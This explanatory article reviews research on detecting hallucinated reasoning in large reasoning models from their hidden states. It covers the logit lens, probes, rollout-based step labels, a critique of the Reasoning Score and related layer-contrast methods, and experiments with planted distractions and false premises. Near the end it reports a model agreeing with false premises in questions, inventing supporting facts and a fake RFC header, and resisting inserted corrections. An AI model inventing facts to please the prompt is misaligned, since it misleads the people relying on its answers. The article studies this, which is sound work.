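# Detecting hallucinated reasoning in large reasoning models from internal activations

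## What hallucinated reasoning is and how activations are read

A large reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o-series are early examples. Developers typically train these models with reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. The resulting text can run to thousands of words, with restarts, checks and changes of plan. Most of it reads like competent work, but some of it is wrong in ways that readers don't easily catch. Researchers have therefore started to look for errors in the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word. This requires access to the model's internals, so most of the work uses models whose weights are public.

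A trace is the whole reasoning text from one attempt at a question, and a step is a segment of it. There is no agreed rule for where a step ends. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, cut a trace at words such as "But", "However" and "Hmm", which tend to mark a change of direction, and then cut again at blank lines. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, also cut at blank lines, then merge neighbouring pieces until every step has at least 400 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, argue that blank lines break up units of meaning, and they trained a model to mark the boundaries instead. A step may be one sentence in one study and several paragraphs in another, so step-level results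 do not carry over directly between studies.

### A coherent argument from a false premise

Hallucinated reasoning is reasoning that reads as coherent but contains a factual or logical error that leads to a wrong conclusion. Take the question of how many days lie between 1 February and 1 March 1900 in the Gregorian calendar, and this invented trace:

1. A year is a leap year if 4 divides it.
2. 4 × 475 = 1900, so 1900 was a leap year.
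3. February 1900 therefore had 29 days.
4. Wait, let me check. 1896 was a leap year, and leap years come every four years, so 1900 was one too.
5. The answer is 29.

The answer is 28. The Gregorian calendar skips the leap day in century years unless they are divisible by 400, so line 1 is false as a general rule, and the later lines follow logically from it. Line 4 is especially misleading because it looks like verification but applies the same faulty rule again, so the check passes.

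A bare claim that February 1900 had 29 days would be an ordinary false statement, which a reader could look up. Here the false claim is part of an argument that makes it more believable. Hallucinated reasoning also differs from a visible blunder, such as stating that 4 does not divide 1900 and then concluding that 1900 was a leap year. Sun and colleagues tried to keep such blunders out of their data by having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score the soundness of each failed trace and then discarding the plainly illogical ones. The boundary between the two is imprecise because it depends on what a particular judge notices.

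Reasoning can also be unfaithful, meaning that the text does not reflect how the model reached its answer. A model could settle on 29 some other way and write the five lines afterwards. Subhnil and colleagues mention this gap between verbal reports and computation as a reason to look at internal signals. Faithfulness is separate from truth, since a model might use the false leap-year rule exactly as written, or might give a flawless derivation of 28 that played no part in producing the number.

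The false premise can also come from the question. In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote questions about internet protocol specifications and planted factual errors in them. They sampled several responses per question and kept only questions on which the responses agreed closely enough. Of 863 such questions, 484 entered the group with hallucinated answers and 92, or 10.66%, entered the group in which the model rejected the errors. The other 287 entered neither group, so the 10.66% figure does not mean that the model accepted the errors in the remaining nine-tenths of questions.

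### Hidden states, the logit lens and probes

For every token in the text, a language model holds a vector, usually a few thousand numbers long, called the hidden state. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds an update to it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write this as

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell),$$

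where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is what the layer contributes. Part of the update comes from attention, which assigns a weight to each earlier token and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. Attention is how the "29" in line 5 can depend on line 3. The rest of the update comes from a small network that works on each token separately.

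After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the output matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The product is a list of scores, called logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities for the next token. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The logit lens applies that last operation early. It takes the hidden state after some middle layer and puts it straight through the output matrix $W_U$:

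$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U,$$

where LayerNorm is the rescaling. This amounts to setting the contribution of all remaining layers to zero, and it gives a provisional next-token prediction for each layer. In the leap-year trace, at the point just before the number in line 3, a middle layer might favour "28" and the final layer "29". Whether any real model does this is an empirical question, but it is the kind of thing the lens could show.

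The logit lens could also produce nonsense. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often just the input token. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically gave some words too much probability. At most layers, its average output differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits. On the same measure, the final outputs of a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family differed by only 0.0068 bits. One cause is that layers can encode the same information in different ways, and the output matrix fits only the last layer's encoding. Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a translation for each layer and applies it before the output matrix. Sun and colleagues' Reasoning Score, which measures how far late-layer predictions differ from the final one, uses the plain logit lens, so some of the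 difference it measures may come from mismatched encodings.

A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and learns to predict a label, such as whether the final answer is correct. The simplest kind computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and training on labelled examples sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. More elaborate probes read the hidden states of many steps together. The logit lens can only produce next-token predictions, whereas a researcher can train a probe for any label at all, and this freedom is also the trouble with it. Belrose and colleagues warn that probes can learn to rely on spurious features. If wrong traces tend to be longer, a probe can score well by picking up length, and nothing in its accuracy will give that away.

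Studies usually report a detector's performance as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong case a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three wrong traces score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two right ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The wrong trace scores higher in five of the six wrong–right pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

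Most of a detector's alarms can be false even when its AUROC is 0.8. If 100 of 1,000 traces are wrong, a detector that catches 80 of them and also flags a fifth of the 900 correct traces raises 260 alarms, of which fewer than a third are justified.

### Three labels that can disagree

Studies that use the same terms can define a "wrong case" differently. Some label the final answer by whether it matches the known solution, which is the easiest label to obtain. Others label individual steps. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding context.

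Still other studies ask whether the model can recover. They stop the trace after a given step, let the model continue from there several times, and count how many of these continuations, called rollouts, end in the right answer. If $K$ rollouts start after step $t$, the estimated chance of success is

$$\hat p_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} Y^{(j)},$$

where $Y^{(j)}$ is 1 if rollout $j$ ends correctly and 0 if it does not. Subhnil and colleagues call a wrong trace unrecoverable from the first step at which this rate is at most 0.1 and stays there at every later point they test. Sun and colleagues use nearly the same cutoff: they label a trace hallucinated only if, from some step onward, more than 90% of 16 rollouts fail.

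A small sign error shows how much the labels can differ. Suppose a model is solving 3 − 2(x − 4) = 5, whose solution is x = 3.

| Step | What the trace does | Valid by itself? | Right answer still within reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expands the bracket to get 3 − 2x − 8 = 5 | No, it should be + 8 | Yes |
| 2 | Solves this for x = −5 | Follows from step 1, but false | Yes |
| 3 | Puts −5 into the original equation and gets 21, not 5 | Yes | Yes |
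| 4 | Expands again with + 8 and gets x = 3 | Yes | Yes |

This trace is correct if judged by its final answer. If judged by step validity, it contains an error at step 1, but papers differ on how to label what follows. Yang and colleagues label step 2 incorrect because it builds on the error (error propagation) and the later steps correct because they repair it (error cessation). *The Weakest Link Tells It All* instead labels prefixes, each of which includes everything from the question up to a given step. Once a prefix contains an error, so does every longer one, so the completed trace is labeled as containing an error even though its final answer is right. If judged by recoverability, the trace has no error at any step, provided that rollouts from steps 1 and 2 usually correct the mistake.

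If the trace stops at step 2 and answers −5, the final answer is wrong and step 1 is still invalid. The recoverability label, however, depends on what the model tends to do next, even though the two lines of algebra are the same. If the model usually checks the result and fixes the sign in rollouts, the trace has no unrecoverable step, and Subhnil and colleagues would call it a near miss. If it almost never does, the sign error is the unrecoverable step.

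Rollouts can also make a valid step look bad, because the step starts an approach that the model cannot finish. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, measured how often rollout labels disagree with human judgments. They took mathematical solutions whose steps human annotators had judged one by one, and labelled the same steps with rollouts from seven models. The rollout labels matched the human ones with an accuracy of 0.61 to 0.67. Accuracy rose to at most 0.71 when they used a language model to identify rollouts that had succeeded only by correcting the step, and stopped counting those as successes.

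*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared rollouts with a language model that judged each step directly. The two methods agreed on the location of the error in only about 40% of the data. The researchers also had people check solutions with correct final answers. A substantial share of these solutions contained faulty steps, and the share was larger on harder problems.

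Both studies used instruction-tuned models, most of them specialised in mathematics, rather than reasoning models, which write long, self-correcting traces. Steps seem harder to label reliably when a trace corrects itself. Yang and colleagues trained two models to write long traces and used rollouts from each to label the steps of the same 1,000 solutions. The two sets of labels matched on 79% of the steps, and agreement fell as solutions grew longer. They also tested three published step verifiers on traces with correct answers. The verifiers accepted 98%, 93% and 79% of the traces without errors as correct, compared with 88%, 59% and 27% of those that contained an error and then repaired it.

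Xie and colleagues treat the dependence on the rollout model as noise, arguing that the correctness of a step should not depend on which model continues from it. That is reasonable if rollouts are used as a convenient proxy for validity. Zhang and colleagues make a more useful distinction between judging the current step and estimating the chance of future success. Finding where an argument goes wrong requires judging the step, while deciding whether to abandon an attempt and start again requires estimating its chance of success. An AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing which of these labels the detector had to predict.

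### Effort, confidence and truth

Hidden states carry some information about whether a statement is true, but the quantities easiest to extract from them measure effort, confidence or fluency. These include how much the late layers still change a prediction (effort), how sharply the probabilities concentrate on one token (confidence), and how predictable the text is (fluency). The central difficulty for every detection method is that none of these quantities directly measures truth.

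More reflection did not indicate better reasoning in the traces that Lu and colleagues studied. They counted an average of 4.40 explicit acts of reflection in traces with correct answers and 9.33 in traces where the model hallucinated on a question with no planted errors. Hedging words such as "perhaps" were also more frequent in the hallucinated traces, averaging 37.14 per trace compared with 16.92 in the correct ones. The groups contained different questions, so harder questions may explain both the reflection and the errors. Lu and colleagues also report that the model's apparent confidence in false claims tended to rise as it revisited them, much as the check in line 4 of the leap-year trace would strengthen confidence in a wrong answer.

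*First Try Matters* (2025) supports this with evidence from training. Training on data rich in reflection made models more accurate mainly by improving their first attempts, not by helping them correct errors. Sun and colleagues found that in wrong traces, a step with an extremely high Reasoning Score often introduced an error right after a correct step. They took these steps only from traces they had already labelled as hallucinated, so the result shows that heavy late-layer computation can coincide with error but doesn't establish how often this happens.

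Whether a detector can find the error may depend on what the model has learned. If the model learned the exception for century years but failed to apply it in line 1, its hidden states might hold a trace of the conflict, which a detector could in principle find. If the model never learned the exception, nothing inside it contradicts the five lines. A detector could then rely only on indirect signs, such as hesitation or an unfamiliar topic, which also appear when a model solves a hard problem correctly.

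## How the Reasoning Score measures depth

One of these indirect signs is how much a model's provisional prediction still changes in its later layers. Sun and colleagues measure this with their Reasoning Score, which they introduced in May 2025 and published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in *Mechanistic Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). They claim that the score separates genuine deep reasoning from shallow pattern matching.

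That claim depends on the hypothesis that early layers mostly carry information to where the model needs it, and later layers reason with that information. Sun and colleagues infer that the model is working something out if its predicted next word is still changing in the later layers, and that it is producing a familiar continuation if the prediction has already settled. The score requires no labeled examples or trained classifier, so it is easy to apply to any model with public weights.

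### From hidden states to a step score

Suppose a model has written $m$ tokens and is about to write $t_{m+1}$. The calculation applies the logit lens to $h_m^{(j)}$, the hidden state of the latest token after layer $j$. LayerNorm first rescales this state, because hidden states tend to get longer as successive layers add their updates. Without the rescaling, predictions from later layers could look sharper merely because the vectors were longer.

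The output matrix $W_U$ then gives the logits $z$, and softmax gives the probability $q_j(v)$ of each token $v$:

$$z = \text{LayerNorm}\big(h_m^{(j)}\big)\,W_U, \qquad q_j(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

The same operation at the final layer $N$ gives $q_N$, the model's actual next-token distribution.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart the two distributions are. It compares each of them with their average. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$,

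$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_v P(v)\ln\frac{P(v)}{M(v)} + \tfrac12\sum_v Q(v)\ln\frac{Q(v)}{M(v)}.$$

Each of the two sums is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. Identical distributions have a JSD of 0. If $P$ and $Q$ share no tokens, $M$ is half of $P$ wherever $P$ is above zero and half of $Q$ wherever $Q$ is above zero. Both sums then equal ln 2, so the JSD reaches its maximum of ln 2, or about 0.693.

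The last two operations are averages. Sun and colleagues average the JSD over a chosen set $\mathcal{J}$ of late layers, and then over all the tokens in the step $c_k$:

$$R_k = \frac{1}{|c_k|}\sum_{t_{m+1}\in c_k}\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{J}|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{J}}\text{JSD}\big(q_N(t_{m+1}),\,q_j(t_{m+1})\big).$$

They worked mainly with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 28-layer model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. For this model they selected from layers 14, 16, 18, 20, 22, 24 and 26, so "late" covers everything from the midpoint onwards. For the 48-layer, 14-billion-parameter version, they selected from layers 32, 36, 40, 42, 44 and 46. They do not explain the uneven gaps in the second list, or say whether every experiment used every listed layer.

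### The calculation with three words

Take the leap-year trace again, just before the model writes the number of days in line 3, and pretend that the vocabulary has only three words. Suppose that two late layers and the final layer give these probabilities:

| Layer | "29" | "28" | "30" | JSD from final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.223 |
| 26 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
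| Final | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

For layer 20, the average distribution $M$ is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The third word has the same probability everywhere and contributes nothing, which leaves

$$0.8\ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.2374, \qquad 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.4} \approx 0.2085.$$

Half the total is 0.223. Averaging the two late layers gives the token a score of 0.113. If the step's only other token is "days", with a JSD of 0.003 at both late layers, the step score is (0.113 + 0.003)/2, or about 0.058.

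In this example, the late layers replace the right number with the wrong one. If we swap the labels "28" and "29" throughout, the late layers correct a mistake instead, but every value in the score's calculation stays the same. The score can therefore be high whether the late layers correct a mistake or introduce one.

The average over layers makes a token's score depend on when its prediction settles. Suppose a prediction stays at (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) up to some layer and then jumps to its final value. With all seven layers of the 7B model's list, the token would score as follows:

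| Where the jump happens | Listed layers that differ from the final one | Token score |
|---|---|---|
| Before layer 14 | 0 of 7 | 0 |
| Between layers 14 and 16 | 1 of 7 | 0.032 |
| Between layers 20 and 22 | 4 of 7 | 0.127 |
| After layer 26 | 7 of 7 | 0.223 |

The score measures depth in this sense. A related measure, the deep-thinking ratio, is the share of tokens whose prediction settles only in the last layers. The top row is a problem because a model could do a lot of computation in its first 13 layers, reach an answer and not change it in later layers, and the token would score zero, just like a token that was obvious from the start.

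Averaging over tokens can hide a single important change. If one token in a ten-token step has a JSD of 0.223 and the other nine have 0.003, the step scores 0.025. In a 400-token step with one such token, the score is about 0.0035, compared with 0.0029 if that token had been like the rest. Most words in a long step are grammar and repetition, so its score barely reflects the one number the argument depends on.

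### DoLa, an earlier use of the same comparison

Researchers were comparing layers by JSD before anyone applied the idea to reasoning traces. Chuang, Xie and colleagues, in *DoLa*, used it to make language models more factual. The name stands for "decoding by contrasting layers". At each token, the method finds the candidate layer whose prediction has the largest JSD from the final one, and then scores every word by how much its probability has grown since that layer:

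$$j^* = \arg\max_{j}\,\text{JSD}(q_N, q_j), \qquad s(v) = \ln q_N(v) - \ln q_{j^*}(v).$$

In the three-word example, DoLa would select layer 20. The probability of "29" rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so its score is ln 4, or about 1.39, while the probability of "28" falls from 0.7 to 0.1, so its score is about −1.95. DoLa scores only words that have a reasonably high probability in the final layer, because otherwise a word whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million would get the highest score.

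DoLa uses the layer with the largest divergence to change the model's output, whereas the Reasoning Score averages the divergence over layers and uses the average only as a measurement. The two methods choose their layers in a similar way. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how DoLa splits a model's layers into contiguous ranges and picks one range by testing on validation data. DoLa's users may restrict the search to even-numbered layers, only to save computation, because each additional layer requires another multiplication by the output matrix, one of the largest matrices in the model.

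The two methods also interpret the same signal differently. Chuang and colleagues found that LLaMA, Meta's open-weight model family, tends to change its predictions in the higher layers when predicting factual information. They write that other predictions are usually settled in the early layers. They connect the late change with stored knowledge, citing earlier work that located "knowledge neurons" in the topmost layers.

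On that account, a late change can mean that the model has just recalled a fact. A model that names the capital of Washington State might rank Seattle first through the middle layers and switch to Olympia near the end. Few people would call this deep reasoning. A step full of names and dates could then score higher than a step of careful algebra, because recalling facts produces late changes and algebra may not. This possibility matters for Sun and colleagues' results because their dataset includes questions that require combining several facts.

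### Scores that do not fit the formula

Sun and colleagues report scores multiplied by 100,000 and treat a step as overthinking when its score is above 4. They chose this threshold by looking at cases and kept it for the later experiments. Ordinary scores seem to lie in the same range, since they call two neighbouring steps stable if their scores differ by less than 0.1 and look for spikes among rises of more than 1.

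These numbers are far too small for the published formula. The two-token step above scores 0.058, or about 5,800 after scaling. Layer 26 alone would contribute 292, even though it barely differs from the final layer, and the largest possible score is 69,315. A scaled score of 4 corresponds to an average JSD of 0.00004. In the three-word example, moving half a percentage point of probability from "29" to "28" would produce that, and it would be strange to call such a step extreme. Some further normalisation, which the paper does not describe, must be reducing the scores.

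DoLa's code offers a possible explanation. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and software, publishes a version that departs from the textbook calculation in three ways:

- It averages the terms of the divergence over the vocabulary, whereas the standard definition, as in PyTorch's *JSDivergence*, sums them. Averaging divides the result by the number of tokens in the vocabulary.
- It reverses the two arguments of each KL divergence, so that it weights the logarithms by the average distribution $M$ instead of by $P$ or $Q$.
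- It applies the output matrix to intermediate hidden states without the LayerNorm rescaling.

The models that Sun and colleagues used have vocabularies of about 152,000 tokens. Dividing by 152,000 and multiplying by 100,000 reduces a number to about two-thirds of its value, so a standard JSD could never exceed 0.46 and no step would reach 4. With the arguments reversed, the divergence has no upper limit, because it keeps growing as one layer's probability for the other's most likely token approaches zero. A threshold of 4 would then correspond to a divergence of about 6.1, which is large but possible. Together, averaging and reversing the arguments would produce scores of about the right size.

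The layer lists are a second clue. For a 28-layer model, the setting in the Hugging Face code that selects high layers returns 14, 16, 18, 20, 22, 24 and 26, exactly the list for Sun and colleagues' 7B model. For the 48-layer model, the same setting returns every even layer from 28 to 46, which is close to their list but not an exact match. Sun and colleagues do not mention DoLa in the 2025 paper, so shared code is only a guess, and the units remain unexplained.

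If the guess is right, the experiments measured something other than the formula's JSD. The reversed divergence gives much more weight to words to which one of the layers assigns almost no probability. Its average also depends on the size of the vocabulary. For a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary, a threshold of 4 would correspond to a divergence of 1.3 instead of 6.1, and many more steps would count as overthinking. Anyone applying the score to another model would have to reset the threshold.

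### Whether the late layers do the reasoning

To support the claim that different layers have different functions, Sun and colleagues cite studies of arithmetic, of questions that combine several facts, and of models that merge vision with language. One of the arithmetic studies uses causal mediation analysis, which means altering an internal component and measuring how the answer changes. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between layers and answers because it shows that the component contributes to the answer.

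Sun and colleagues also cite *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* to support the idea that later layers do the complex work. In that paper, Nikankin and colleagues argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many simple rules that each cover some cases. For example, one rule could be that a number ending in 7 plus a number ending in 5 ends in 2. Together, such rules can pick out the right answer without the model carrying out the procedure taught at school. But a collection of rules for recognising cases is very close to what most people mean by pattern matching. If late layers do arithmetic this way, heavy late-layer activity cannot be what distinguishes reasoning from pattern matching.

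Writing a long trace also differs from answering a short question, because the text stores intermediate results and leaves the layers less to do at each token. A model that must give 17 × 24 immediately has to do all the work inside its layers. A reasoning model can write 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 = 408, and each number is easier to predict than 408 would have been from the question alone. If breaking a problem into small pieces lets predictions settle earlier, careful reasoning might lower the score. Studies of short arithmetic problems cannot show whether this happens, because those problems involve no written working.

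A direct test would compute the score from early, middle and late layers and compare how well each version identifies good steps. Sun and colleagues instead used only the later layers for the Reasoning Score, based on the earlier studies. They varied the layers only for another part of their detector, which measures how much attention later steps give to earlier ones. They expected early layers to work best for that part because they hypothesized that early layers transmit information.

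That comparison is informative only for the questions that combine several facts. On mathematics and science questions, Sun and colleagues' detector, a weighted sum of several signals, gave the attention signal a weight of zero for this task, so changing the attention layers could not affect the result. Early and late layers therefore gave the same performance to four decimal places, which they describe as a limited influence. On the questions that combine several facts, the detector ranked a hallucinated trace as more suspect than every truthful one for 76.6% of questions with early attention layers and 72.3% with late ones. This difference is in the expected direction, but it concerns where attention carries information and does not show where the model reasons.

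In *Test-time Prompt Intervention*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) compute nearly the same score from early layers instead of late ones. They average the JSD between the final layer and a set of early layers, and they also describe the result as reasoning depth. At certain points while a model is writing, they generate several possible next steps and choose among them by combining this score with perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model. They note that always choosing the step with the lowest perplexity can lead a model to repeat itself.

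This version measures from early layers, so it captures changes anywhere in the rest of the model, including the late layers. The two scores will probably agree on many tokens, but they differ when a prediction settles in the middle. If a token's prediction changes completely at layer 10 and never again, its score is high when measured from early layers and zero when measured from layers 14 to 26, so one method would count it as deep and the other as shallow. This disagreement is easy to miss because both groups use "depth" for a distance to the final layer, without establishing which part of that distance corresponds to reasoning.

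The notes in the Hugging Face code give a small reason to doubt that the late layers add most of the reasoning. They recommend contrasting the final layer with low layers for reasoning tasks with long answers, and with high layers for tasks with short answers. A contrast with low layers amplifies everything the model adds after them, while a contrast with high layers amplifies only the last additions. If those last additions contained most of the reasoning, one might expect the high setting to suit reasoning tasks. This evidence is weak because the advice is about which setting improves a model's answers, and a setting can improve answers for reasons other than amplifying the reasoning.

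### Other causes of late changes

Even if late layers do some of the reasoning, the predictions read from them can change for other reasons. One is the logit lens's error, which Belrose and colleagues measured. Suppose that layer 20 in the three-word example already favours "29" at (0.75, 0.15, 0.1), but encodes this differently from the last layer. The lens might then return (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The measured JSD would be 0.223 even though the prediction had hardly changed and the later layers had only changed how it was encoded.

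If the lens added the same error to every token at a given layer, all the scores would rise together and comparisons between steps would still hold. But if the error were larger for some kinds of token, such as digits or mathematical symbols, steps with many of those tokens would look deeper. One could then mistake a difference in subject matter for a difference in reasoning.

Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens could help to check this. Its translation for layer $\ell$ consists of a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$,

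$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\,W_U,$$

and training adjusts them until the result matches the final layer's predictions as closely as possible. Sun and colleagues do not report a version of their score with this correction. If its scores ranked steps in the same order as the plain version, lens error would be a less serious worry.

The corrected score can understate late changes. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, so it learns to predict what the later layers usually do, including useful computation if it is regular enough. Correcting the translation error would therefore also remove some real late computation from the score. A plain lens can overstate late changes, so a result would be most reassuring if it held under both lenses.

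Both lenses are also limited to next-word predictions. When a model is in the middle of a proof, its hidden states may encode an assumption that it will use three lines later, and this need not affect the next word. *HARP*, a method for detecting hallucinations, assumes that hidden states have separable parts for linguistic expression and internal reasoning. If that is broadly right, a score based on next-word predictions could miss much of the reasoning part. A step with a low score might involve a lot of computation that has not yet affected the text.

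Word choice is a more ordinary cause. JSD treats tokens as unrelated labels, so it doesn't account for whether two words mean the same thing. If the three words are "so", "thus" and "but", and the late layers shift the probability from "thus" to "so", the JSD is 0.223, the same as when the model changed its answer about the number of days in February. Reasoning traces contain many places where several words would work equally well, and changes of style there have the same weight in the step's average as changes of substance.

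Late layers can also change the model's confidence without changing how it ranks the candidate words. Suppose a late layer gives (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and the final layer gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Multiplying every logit by three turns the first distribution into the second. The ranking is unchanged, but the JSD is 0.051, about 17 times that of the small shift at layer 26. LayerNorm removes differences in the overall length of the hidden state, but a vector of the same length can still produce sharper predictions if it aligns better with the output matrix.

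The score depends on the final layer's confidence even when the late layer gives every word the same probability. If a late layer gives each of the three words a probability of one third, its JSD from a final distribution of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) is 0.116, but its JSD from (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) is only 0.002. The score is almost fifty times higher in the first case only because the model ends up more certain.

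Sun and colleagues sampled 200 steps at random from their dataset and found that steps with higher Reasoning Scores had lower perplexity. They explain this by saying that deep reasoning leads to more predictable output. The same correlation would appear if the score partly measured final confidence, since confident predictions lie further from vague intermediate ones. But confidence cannot fully explain the score. In hallucinated traces, the steps that followed a sharp rise to a score above 4 had higher perplexity than steps from stable stretches of correct traces, despite their higher scores. In those steps at least, the late layers were changing the prediction without making the model more certain of its words.

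## Experiments with planted distractions and edited traces

Late layers can change a prediction for many reasons, so a high Reasoning Score does not by itself show deep reasoning. To test whether the score tracks depth, Sun and colleagues added distractions to school maths problems, which gave them steps they could call shallow without relying on the score. Other researchers have planted false facts in questions or rewritten single steps of a trace. In all these experiments, the researchers know what they changed and where, but they seldom know this about mistakes a model makes on its own.

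### An irrelevant sentence in a maths problem

Suppose a baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and 15 in the afternoon, and four of the afternoon loaves are slightly smaller than the rest. The baker sells 27 loaves in total, regardless of their size. A model that writes 27 − 4 = 23 has probably reacted to the wording, because school problems that mention "smaller" or "fewer" often call for subtraction. Mirzadeh and colleagues built a test called GSM-NoOp from problems like this in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), and they took models' errors on it as a sign of pattern matching.

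The test was not public, so Sun and colleagues made their own version. They drew 300 problems at random from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, invented an irrelevant statement for each problem and worked it into the text. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B then attempted the problems, and the researchers kept only the outputs with correct answers so that hallucinated traces would not affect the comparison. GPT-4o scored each step from 0 to 1 for how far the added statement had misled it. The researchers told it to give 0 to a step that mentioned the statement but explained why it was irrelevant.

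The misled steps had significantly lower Reasoning Scores than the others. This gives the score some support, because misled steps should have scored higher if late-layer changes mostly reflected confusion. But a significant difference between averages doesn't mean that the score can tell individual misled steps from the others. With enough steps, even a small difference can be significant in a t-test, and steps from the same trace are not independent, which makes the test too lenient.

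Copying could also produce the result. A step that takes up the distraction is likely to repeat its words, and once a model has written "four of the afternoon", the next few words are easy to predict. Those predictions could settle early and lower the score even if the model reasoned as much as usual. Steps that repeat the phrase in order to reject it offer a fairly simple check, because they contain the same copied words but should involve real reasoning about them. GPT-4o's instructions put those steps in the "not misled" group with all the others, so they would need to be scored separately. If they also scored low, copying would be the better explanation.

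The labels are also weak, because GPT-4o both wrote the distractions and judged which steps contained mistakes caused by them. It judged each step from only the phrase and that step, without the problem or the rest of the trace. It could recognise 27 − 4 = 23 as a mistake caused by the smaller loaves, but it might miss the same mistake in a later step such as "so the total is 23", which doesn't show where the number came from.

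The experiment also can't show that low scores warn of wrong answers, because Sun and colleagues kept only correct outputs. Every misled step in the comparison came from a trace that still reached the right answer, so none was part of hallucinated reasoning. Their only evidence about wrong answers at this stage came from one problem for which they sampled both a right and a wrong trace. In both traces, steps that took up the distraction typically scored low, and later attempts to correct them scored higher.

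### False facts about internet protocols

The sentence about the smaller loaves is true but useless. In a 2025 study at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Lu and colleagues planted falsehoods instead. Their questions were based on protocol specifications called RFCs ("requests for comments"), numbered documents against which each claim can be checked. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the questions with planted errors, which were "why" questions that each contained three false claims adapted from a real RFC. It then answered each question five times. A question entered the hallucinated group if at least four answers failed to correct the errors, and the control group only if all five answers corrected all three.

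One of these questions is why network nodes must validate UDP checksums to prevent HMAC forgery. The premise is false because a UDP checksum detects damaged data, while an HMAC, a code computed with a secret key, guards against forgery by itself. The model's trace includes the point that the HMAC should already provide authentication. It then goes through several arrangements in which the checksum might still matter and ends with a defense of the premise.

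This was typical. In the hallucinated group, the model adopted only 26% of the planted errors, corrected 29% and rejected 45%. Its answers were still wrong, which Lu and colleagues trace to false claims that the model added itself. It added an average of 5.25 per trace and kept 56% of them. They attribute these additions to a bias towards agreeing with the prompt, which leads the model to make up facts that would make the question's premise true. A detector that checked only the steps repeating a planted claim would miss most of the false material in such a trace.

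Another hallucinated group contains no planted errors. It consists of 439 look-up questions, such as when an RFC was published or which older RFC it replaced. When asked which document RFC 3866 replaced, the model gave RFC 3866 a false title about email headers, though the document is about language tags in a directory protocol. Later in the trace, the model made up an official-looking header for the document, with an author, a date and the same false title, and treated it as confirmation.

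Lu and colleagues conclude that reflection reinforces errors. In the traces with planted errors, the model repeated each key false claim 2.06 times on average, compared with 1.31 times for key claims in correct traces. They acknowledge that they inferred the model's rising confidence from reading traces and did not measure it. Using a perplexity-based measure, they found that uncertainty about individual claims fell later in the text, but it fell in all four groups, including the two with correct answers.

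The paper's own counts also don't fit the conclusion well. On the look-up questions, the model corrected or rejected 54% of its own false claims, compared with 26% in the correct traces. It therefore removed a larger share of its errors when it hallucinated, but it made far more of them, 6.73 per trace against 0.73. The questions also differ in kind, because the correct traces answer "why" questions. A model can work out part of an explanation by reasoning, but not a publication date that it never learned.

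### What happens when someone corrects the first error

If one early error drives the rest of a trace, correcting it should help. Lu and colleagues tested this on 40 hallucinated traces. They used OpenAI's o3 to find the first false sentence in each, kept only traces for which it picked the same sentence in five runs, and checked its choices by hand. They then inserted a correction, phrased like the model's own thinking, before, at or after that sentence. They deleted the rest of the trace and had a model continue from there.

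When a correction was inserted into a reasoning trace, the continuation accepted it in 71.83% of cases but reversed the hallucination in only 22.5%. Insertions before the first error influenced later reasoning more than insertions at or after it. Lu and colleagues call this pattern "chain disloyalty" and describe the traces as resisting correction.

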